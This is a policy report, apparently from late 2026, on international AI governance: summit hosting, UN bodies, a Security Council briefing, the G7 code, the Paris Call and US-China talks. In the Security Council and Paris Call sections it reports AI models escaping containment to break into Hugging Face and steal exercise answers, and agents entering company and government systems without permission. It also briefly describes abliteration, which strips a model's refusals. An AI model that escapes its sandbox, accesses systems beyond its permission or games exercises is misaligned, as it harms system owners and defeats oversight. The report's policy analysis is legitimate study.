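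The paper lists 16 possible members for Track 1. Seven are European, namely the EU itself, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are the United States, Canada, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America, and Kenya is left out even though it helped found the network of AI safety institutes. The paper predicts complaints about exclusivity but says a smaller group could agree on more. That is probably right, but governments outside the group would be exposed to the risks its members accepted, so they would need a way to question its decisions.

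In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues argued again for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings. The table compares the original proposals with what had happened by December 2026.

| Question | Proposal of January 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Regions take turns; countries in each region bid, and Track 1 members choose two years ahead | Hosts named through 2028, by informal agreement |
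| Who does the administration? | A small permanent team works with the host's staff | Each host still makes its own arrangements |
| Who attends? | A core group for advanced AI, and a wider group for public benefits | One broad summit planned for 2027 |
| Who sets the agenda? | A Track 1 committee keeps a plan for several years; past, present and next hosts work together | The host, with the next host as co-chair |
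| How often? | Every year, with a smaller meeting of ministers and experts in between | 16 months between New Delhi and Geneva |

A secretariat would fill an important gap by keeping a record of what governments and companies promised and asking them about it a year later. International meetings usually grow out of an organisation that already has staff. The UN's climate summits, for example, have a secretariat set up under a treaty. The AI summits began without such an organisation, so governments would now have to agree on who pays for the staff and where they work. Velasco and colleagues noted that using an existing organisation could cause distrust. China, for instance, is not a member of the OECD.

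Fewer leaders might also want to host a summit if a permanent committee decided everything in advance. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it and take credit for it. To avoid discouraging them, the proposed permanent team would be small, and the host would stay in charge of its own summit's results.

They also disagreed about timing. The memo recommends one summit a year. After Paris, de Zoete called for one every six months, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. He argued that an annual summit was too slow because companies were releasing new models every quarter. The gaps between summits have grown each time, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to about nine, then 12 and now 16. An interim meeting of experts and ministers would therefore be one of the more useful proposals, and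 probably one of the cheapest.

### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to encourage "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the word "safe", which was missing in New Delhi, but safe use is not the same as a safe model. A hospital that uses an AI system responsibly can still be attacked by someone using a more capable one.

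ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the 2027 Geneva summit. The government has said that sponsors must not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. Before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups can join a series of events called Road to Geneva. These may improve the agenda, but they are open consultations, not the small technical meetings that the Oxford group wanted.

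Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department is leading preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit, said in July 2026 that Switzerland would stress participation by developing countries and closer links between rules, science and practical uses of AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), an earlier consultation report for the Swiss hosts, also favoured practical implementation and wide participation throughout the preparations.

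By October, members of every group in the Swiss parliament were asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, according to Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would damage the whole economy. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. The government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the members' motion, according to Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*. Andrey supports the motion, so he may be optimistic about how far ministers will go. They have not published an agenda that includes negotiations on extreme risks.

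Swiss officials have also said they want continuity between summits and are considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop suggested a public register that gives every promise a named owner and a date, with a review halfway to the next summit. They also asked for travel money and help with visas, since many groups from poorer countries cannot otherwise get to Geneva. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil-society groups, commits to tracking past and future summit promises, which would do part of a secretariat's job. But a company or minister can ignore an outside group's questions more easily than those of a body that governments have set up.

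The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India likewise co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own. Co-chairing gives the next host some experience, but as New Delhi showed, it does not guarantee that any particular subject stays on the agenda. The Emirates have a direct interest in the Seoul commitments because two Emirati developers signed them.

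## What has the United Nations added?

The United Nations has opened the discussion of AI to every country and set up a scientific panel to inform that discussion. It has not adopted any rule limiting what developers or governments may do with frontier models. Its 193 members have mostly agreed on general aims, and the Security Council, which can impose duties on all of them, has not done so for AI.

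### From the first resolution to the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. The United States led the drafting. Its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the aim was an international consensus on how to design, develop, deploy and use AI systems, according to the Dumas Clarion (2024). China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, on helping poorer countries build their ability to use AI. China led that resolution and the United States supported it.

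Meanwhile, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked an advisory body of 39 experts what the UN should do. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), they made seven proposals, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN. They decided against proposing an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

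Days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They were more cautious about the fund and asked Guterres only for options for voluntary financing. Members settled how the panel and the dialogue would work eleven months later, in resolution 79/325.

| Text | What it asks of states | What it set up |
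|---|---|---|
| US-led resolution, March 2024 | Put safeguards in place, and stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Nothing |
| China-led resolution, July 2024 | Help developing countries gain skills, infrastructure and access | Nothing |
| *Governing AI for Humanity*, September 2024 | Consider the experts' seven proposals | Nothing by itself |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Cooperate on AI governance and on building capacity | A promise of a panel and a dialogue |
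| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Take part in the dialogue and share experience | The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |

None of these texts is legally binding on states. The General Assembly can only make recommendations to its members, except about how the UN is run. It can also create a new body and tell UN staff to support it, as it did in resolution 79/325, so that resolution has had more practical effect than the other four texts.

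The American position changed considerably. In December 2024, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN thanked the United States for its international leadership in AI governance (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). By 2026, US officials were using UN meetings to argue against global governance of AI.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 drew delegations from 163 countries. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Resolution 79/325 required the first session to take place alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, which was convenient for small delegations that could not afford two trips.

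Safety was not the main purpose. The Dialogue exists to discuss cooperation and share good practice so that AI can support the UN's development goals and help close digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Its organisers divided the discussion into four themes:

- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
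- closing the gaps between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

The organisers had spent six months consulting governments, companies, academics and campaigners, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

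A government with no AI specialists may need capacity before it can do anything about safety, so the ranking does not mean that governments are indifferent to safety. But "capacity" also covers data centres, training courses and cheaper access to models, none of which makes a frontier model safer. Given the ranking, a forum led by governments will probably spend much of its time on these other kinds of capacity.

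Guterres opened the meeting by warning of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. He proposed a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. Governments did not adopt the 2030 target.

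The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, instead of a minister. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola, for the European Union, stressed the need for credible and independent science and warned against a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by weakening their rules. Two months earlier in New York, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, had said that China was promoting global AI governance within the UN framework (Zhang (2026), in *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI*). China also has a group of friendly states at the UN devoted to capacity-building. At one of the group's meetings, the Chinese ambassador said that global governance had to keep pace with the technology (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

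China's position is therefore the closest of the three to the priorities of governments as a group. The position has few drawbacks for China, since Chinese companies can supply many of the models and much of the equipment that poorer countries would use. China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does not depend on the UN.

### What the co-chairs concluded

Governments did not negotiate a declaration in Geneva. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary instead, so no government has to stand by its contents. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

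- AI has great promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access
- gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit
- developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes but is not one of the four areas of convergence. In the first area, the co-chairs mention risk only as something to weigh against opportunity. The omission may accurately reflect a lack of agreement among delegates. Those who agree that children need protection could still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop the release of a model.

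Two weeks after the meeting, people who discussed it with Tanner and colleagues were fairly positive. Several saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, though others found the discussion abstract. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) called it a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to international cooperation are narrowing.

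The second session will be in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. It is the last session members have agreed to hold. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the Scientific Panel will keep writing reports after the meetings they were meant to inform have ended.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). At a debate in September 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword" (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). Three months later, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and security, but the other eleven Council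 members did not join it (Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the presidency that month, called it because of accidents over the summer, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, described in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to take the answers to an exercise they were working on. Versions of Anthropic's Claude also entered a company's systems without permission.

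The Scientific Panel had published a brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after it happened, just as the General Assembly opened, which is a good sign that the panel can work faster than its annual reporting schedule. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Four people from outside government briefed the Council. The table lists their main proposals, which come from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), except for Bengio's call for licensing, which comes from Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

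| Speaker | On AI incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition and a shared reporting system | Licences for frontier AI; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast reporting, and secure channels for sharing new threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests |
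| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what an agent did | More open-source AI, to spread control more widely |

Incident reporting is the most promising of these ideas because all four wanted some form of it and it requires less of governments than the others. A licensing system would need an authority that could refuse a licence, and no UN text on AI provides for one. Amodei's ban would be easier to agree on but might change little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits states from developing such weapons by any means. His proposal for verification is more ambitious.

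Delangue's tone differed from that of the others. He warned against "fear-based narratives" and thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. His solution was open models, which are harder to safeguard.

Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He and Amodei may well have been sincere, but their companies could act on some of what they said now, without the UN's permission, for example by publishing detailed records of their own incidents.

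### No agreed text

Governments disagreed more than the people who briefed them. Barrot compared AI to atomic energy and wanted countries to write rules together at the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his government would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied that worries about control did not justify pausing development or creating a new global structure. China called for shared governance, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026).

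Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted humans to stay in control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. According to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, he added that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. This would give a smaller role to the companies and scientists who had just spoken.

The meeting was a briefing, and neither Borenstein and Peltz nor Xinhua reported any resolution or agreed statement. Barrot called the meeting the first stage of an effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". Calling the effort irreversible is optimistic, given that the United States can veto any resolution.

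The Security Council could in theory do far more than the General Assembly. Once it decides that something threatens international peace, it can impose duties on every state, even those that never agreed to them. It did this in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that stop terrorists and other non-state groups from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to report serious incidents. It would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or the United Kingdom.

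The Council is also poorly equipped to judge such cases. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the meeting, points out that the Council was built to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct it can trace. In the Hugging Face case, software escaped from a company's test and no state attacked anyone. The Council has no regular source of technical advice on AI, although the General Assembly has just created a panel that could provide it. The Center found that the permanent members would not agree to a new body for AI, so it instead recommended regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing experts.

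### Does it help to include everyone?

Supporters of the UN argue that every country exposed to AI's risks should have a say in the rules, and governments want one. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The UN is also one of the few places where American, Chinese and Russian officials regularly discuss AI in front of the countries that depend on their decisions.

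The usual objection is that 193 states can agree only on general language, and the record mostly supports it. Two resolutions, a compact and a two-day meeting have not produced any limit on a frontier model. But the number of members is only part of the explanation, because disagreement between a few powerful states can block a small meeting as easily as a large one. The fifteen-member Security Council agreed on nothing in September. Eleven governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, but most of what they listed was still optional.

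Universal membership is also more useful for some tasks than for others. A limit on training the largest models would depend mainly on the United States and China, and the consent of the other 191 members would add little at first. Universal membership matters more for sharing warnings about incidents. An American company's agent got into an Australian government database, and the next one could get into a hospital system in a country that belongs to no AI group. If only the countries that build AI share warnings, that hospital may be the last to receive them.

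Some observers therefore want the UN to coordinate work that other bodies do. One participant in the discussion held by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN's role to that of an orchestra conductor. For example, New York and California have worked together on a definition of AI incidents, and the OECD has its own system for classifying them. The UN could leave that work to them and instead compare the definitions, show governments where they conflict, and help countries without a system adopt one that already works.

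Coordinating other bodies is a realistic role for the UN, which can bring everyone together but cannot compel them. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not in the driver's seat but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The role depends on the other bodies wanting coordination, and the United States has resisted anything that looks like global governance.

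The UN may not have long to prove useful on AI. Guterres, its most prominent advocate of AI rules, leaves office at the end of 2026. In November he asked governments to agree within a year on a shared framework for managing AI risks, but the last Global Dialogue they have agreed to hold is six months before that deadline.

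## What did the G7 and the Paris Call of November 2026 add?

The G7 gave AI developers a common code of conduct and a public form for reporting on it, but its leaders' AI commitments at their 2026 summit were mainly about children. France went further that November with the Paris Call. Companies that signed promised to build ways to shut down their models, even during training, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories set no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

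### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 began the Hiroshima Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley meeting, G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct that lists eleven actions for organisations developing advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks and reduce them throughout a model's life, watch for misuse after release, report publicly on what a model can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect model weights from theft. Other actions cover labels for AI-generated content, research, technical standards and personal data.

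The G7 was worried about much the same dangers that ministers described in Seoul seven months later, including models that copy themselves or help with biological and chemical weapons. But its code doesn't require companies to say how much risk would be too much. The Seoul commitments added that requirement.

In February 2025 the OECD turned the code into a questionnaire with seven parts, and it publishes the answers online. The companies that pledged to complete the first round included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT. Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare them directly. This is harder with safety frameworks, because each company chooses its own headings.

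The OECD reviewed the first 20 responses in September 2025. Large technology companies generally described more advanced practices than smaller organisations, and few organisations outside that group used watermarks or similar tools. The scheme includes no audit, so these findings depend on what companies chose to report. A company can truthfully answer that it does red-teaming without saying how many testers it used or what they found.

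The G7 updated the form in May 2026, around a meeting of its digital ministers, but Tanner and colleagues noted that the leaders' texts a month later did not mention the Hiroshima Process. This is a bad sign for a voluntary scheme, because companies have little reason to keep filling in a form that leaders no longer talk about.

### Company heads at the Évian summit

France hosted the G7 leaders in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce, along with several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. The leaders and executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure over a working lunch. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt joined the summit's discussions as partner countries.

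The leaders adopted nine declarations, of which the one on protecting minors online had the clearest commitments on AI. It covers safety by design, AI systems suited to a child's age and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The leaders also wanted advanced economies to move from separate national rules towards compatible ones. They discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but Tanner and colleagues report no commitment to do so.

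Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, used the occasion to call for American leadership on AI. According to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*, the Trump administration had forced his company's newest models offline five days earlier to comply with export controls, which Anthropic considered unwarranted. French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist".

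Macron had a point. The United States can restrict a model made by an American company, and governments elsewhere may have no say even if their hospitals and businesses use the model. The episode probably strengthened his interest in an arrangement that several countries would run together.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland published their own text, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on 21 September 2026. It fits on one page and makes three demands, in the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

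- Companies should develop open safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

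In the first demand, the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory, and none of the leaders promised to pass a law. The third demand is more original. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to agree on thresholds but did not, and under this demand the institution would call a meeting of governments when a model crossed one, for instance by becoming able to break into well-defended networks by itself. Somebody would still have to decide where the threshold lay and how to tell that a model had crossed it.

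The first signatories were the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Most frontier developers are based in those six countries, so the call came mainly from governments whose citizens use frontier models built by foreign companies.

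### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Microsoft president Brad Smith.

The signatories said they were building on efforts including the Norwegian and Finnish call, the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments. The table separates what they promised from what they only recognised or said they might do. It is based on the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

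| Part | Firm promises | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | Everyone is "committed to establishing" a common framework and will "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a public repository | The repository "could encompass" test methods and results; everyone will "recognize the role" of the network of AI safety institutes |
| Responsibility | Everyone will "commit to ensure strict compliance" with national safety standards; developers "commit to disclose" abilities, limits and known risks, and "commit to implement" ways to shut models down | Developers support independent testing "where appropriate", "acknowledge" the danger of removed safeguards, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring; governments "recognize the need" for clear liability laws |
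| Incidents and early warning | Everyone is "committed to information sharing"; governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers | Everyone will "recognize the value" of better incident reporting, and of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |

#### A common framework for evaluation

The first part covers misuse and loss of control, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Publishing findings would help governments that cannot test models themselves. For example, a health ministry choosing an AI system could compare several models in one place without relying on each company's marketing.

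The signatories did not define "non-sensitive", so for now whoever runs a test can decide what to withhold. Secrecy makes sense for instructions that might help someone build a weapon, but a company could also call a result sensitive because it is embarrassing. One solution would be to publish that a model had reached a certain level of danger while keeping the test questions secret.

The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version from the Prime Minister of Canada does not. The difference has little practical effect, because no later clause explains how governments would verify that promises were kept.

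#### Responsibility and independent testing

The promise of "strict compliance", which sounds like the toughest in the document, applies to safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. Its effect therefore depends on where a company works, and it requires nothing where a country has no such standards. Mistral, which is French, has to follow the EU's AI Act. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the national authority is the US government, and the executive order that Trump signed in June expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance of new models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

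The signatories were also inconsistent about independent testing. In the sentence on compliance, they all commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". But a few lines later, developers agree to support such testing where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets one institute test some of its models could argue that it does not have to do anything more.

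Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses a border, but they are still far from drafting such a law. Clear rules would matter in a case like the one in Australia, where an American company's agent got into a government database. They could help victims get compensation and give companies a reason to prevent such accidents.

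#### Incidents and early warning

The third part covers serious hacking and loss-of-control incidents, and "precursor signals", which are signs of danger that appear before any serious harm. For example, a developer might notice in an internal test that a model keeps looking for a way around the barrier between it and the internet. Nobody has been hurt, but other developers with similar models would want to know.

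The signatories did not say how soon anyone should report such a signal, or to whom. They called rapid alert systems essential but agreed only that it would be valuable to improve existing arrangements and explore whether a new one would help. This is disappointing, because everyone who briefed the Security Council in September had wanted some form of incident reporting, and two of them, Altman and Amodei, were at the Paris meeting.

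In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal exercise. Had the Paris Call existed then, its promise to have a means of shutting models down during internal use would have applied, but a shutdown mechanism only helps if someone notices the problem in time. The Call would also have encouraged OpenAI to warn other developers and governments afterwards, but would not have set a time limit.

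### Stronger and weaker than Seoul

The Paris Call covers several subjects that the Seoul commitments left out or dealt with only indirectly.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its threshold | Build the means to restrict, pause or shut down models within the company's control |
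| Models used only inside a company | No separate promise | Shutdown mechanisms must cover training and internal use |
| Open-weight models with their safeguards removed | No specific promise | Developers acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it |
| Whistleblowers | No promise | Governments offer confidential channels; developers recognise the importance of reporting lines that protect their researchers |

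At Seoul, companies agreed on when they should stop but not on how they would do it. The Paris Call adds a promise to have the means to stop, without saying when companies would use them. A company that kept both sets of promises would have a rule for when to stop and a working way to do it. But several of the largest developers have weakened their rules since 2024, and the Paris Call does not require them to reverse this. Even a company with no threshold for stopping could keep its Paris promise by building the means to stop and never using them.

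The reference to internal use is a clear improvement, because companies often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them.

The promise is weakest for open-weight models. Developers promised to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes copies that others have downloaded. The signatories also mentioned "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safeguards. Someone with the weights finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights to suppress it, so the model answers many requests it would have refused. Developers acknowledged this risk but named no measure to reduce it, and they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research. Any firm promise would have been difficult for Mistral and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models.

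The protection for whistleblowers may prove the most valuable addition, because employees can often see whether a company is following its own safety framework and outsiders rarely can. Governments made this promise themselves, so it does not depend on a company's goodwill. Each government could keep it by naming an office to receive reports and changing employment law where necessary, and journalists could easily check whether it had.

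### Who signed and who stayed away

The first list had six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It has nine companies:

- Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States
- Cohere from Canada
- Mistral from France
- Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, three smaller European developers

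The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the first list but not the Dutch one, and neither includes an explanation. By 20 November, seventeen states supported the text, according to the UN's technology envoy.

The Paris Call brought in three G7 members, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, that had not been among the first to sign the Norwegian and Finnish call. It was also easier to sign because the governments in Paris did not ask for compulsory testing or mention a new international institution. Germany had signed the September call but was not on the Dutch list in November.

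US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign the call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google, Meta and China did not sign either. Macron nevertheless wrote on social media that he had obtained commitments from everyone. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) lists the same non-signatories without giving their reasons.

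The American refusal is not surprising, since the administration had told the Security Council in September that it did not want a new global structure. The absence of Google and Meta is harder to explain, because both are covered by the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. They may have preferred to make promises only to their own government, but this is a guess.

Only five of the nine companies that signed the Paris Call had also signed the Seoul commitments. The other fifteen of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese companies, did not sign the Paris Call. The Paris Call therefore covers a smaller part of the industry than the Seoul commitments, though its wording is stronger on some subjects.

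### Reactions and first steps

The French AI safety group CeSIA thought the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc pointed out that the companies had not agreed on shared limits on risk. Nichols added it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they would work without the United States and China. These criticisms are fair, since the text is non-binding and contains no dates.

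Some advocates of strict rules supported it anyway. The first civil-society signatories included LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies handle risk. Their support is understandable, because a promise to publish findings or build a shutdown mechanism gives campaigners something definite to ask about later. But without a deadline like the one set at Seoul, campaigners will find it harder to show that a company is late.

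The clearest development in the following weeks was that more governments signed the Paris Call. In early December, companies made a separate set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles. King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia agreed to its ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Google and Nvidia had not signed in Paris, so the principles reached more of the industry, but the principles were not a step towards carrying out the Paris Call.

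After the Paris meeting, Britain still planned to seek global AI standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could present the Paris Call's ideas to the two governments whose support it most needs. Either could also block an agreement, since the G20 works by consensus.

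## What will the United States and China agree to?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rivalry has kept their cooperation narrow, and they have not agreed to limit what their developers build or to test models together. Each country also leads its own group, which mainly offers members trade and access to technology.

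### The texts each country has accepted

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Yes, led the drafting | Yes, co-sponsored |
| Three government texts from Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, July 2024 | Yes | Yes, led the drafting |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Yes | Yes |
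| Joint statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Announced it | Not in the official account of the meeting |

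The two governments have often signed the same texts, but most of those texts were broad and required little. Neither signed the Norwegian and Finnish call or the Paris Call, which asked more of developers than anything both countries had accepted. The American position also changed with the presidency. Joe Biden's administration supported every text in the table that it had a chance to sign, while Donald Trump's has signed only one summit declaration, New Delhi's.

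### One meeting in Geneva and a sentence about nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, and issued no joint statement. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology companies.

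In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of them, since neither was planning to let software launch a missile. It also doesn't cover the systems that advise the people who decide. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system is still in control, at least formally. But the two leaders themselves made the statement, and it addressed a specific danger, so later negotiators could extend it.

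The two governments' next AI dialogue, and the first under Trump, was not until September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump and Xi had agreed to it during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the visit and found that they meant different things by "stability". American officials emphasised practical deals, while Chinese officials emphasised principles. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

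Trade negotiators now handle most of the work in the new talks, whereas diplomats and science officials ran the first round, according to Fudan University (2026). Trade teams meet often and already know each other, so the talks are less likely to lapse after one session. Fudan University also expected the talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. This could harm safety, because a negotiator may be tempted to withhold a useful warning system until the other side makes concessions on computer chips.

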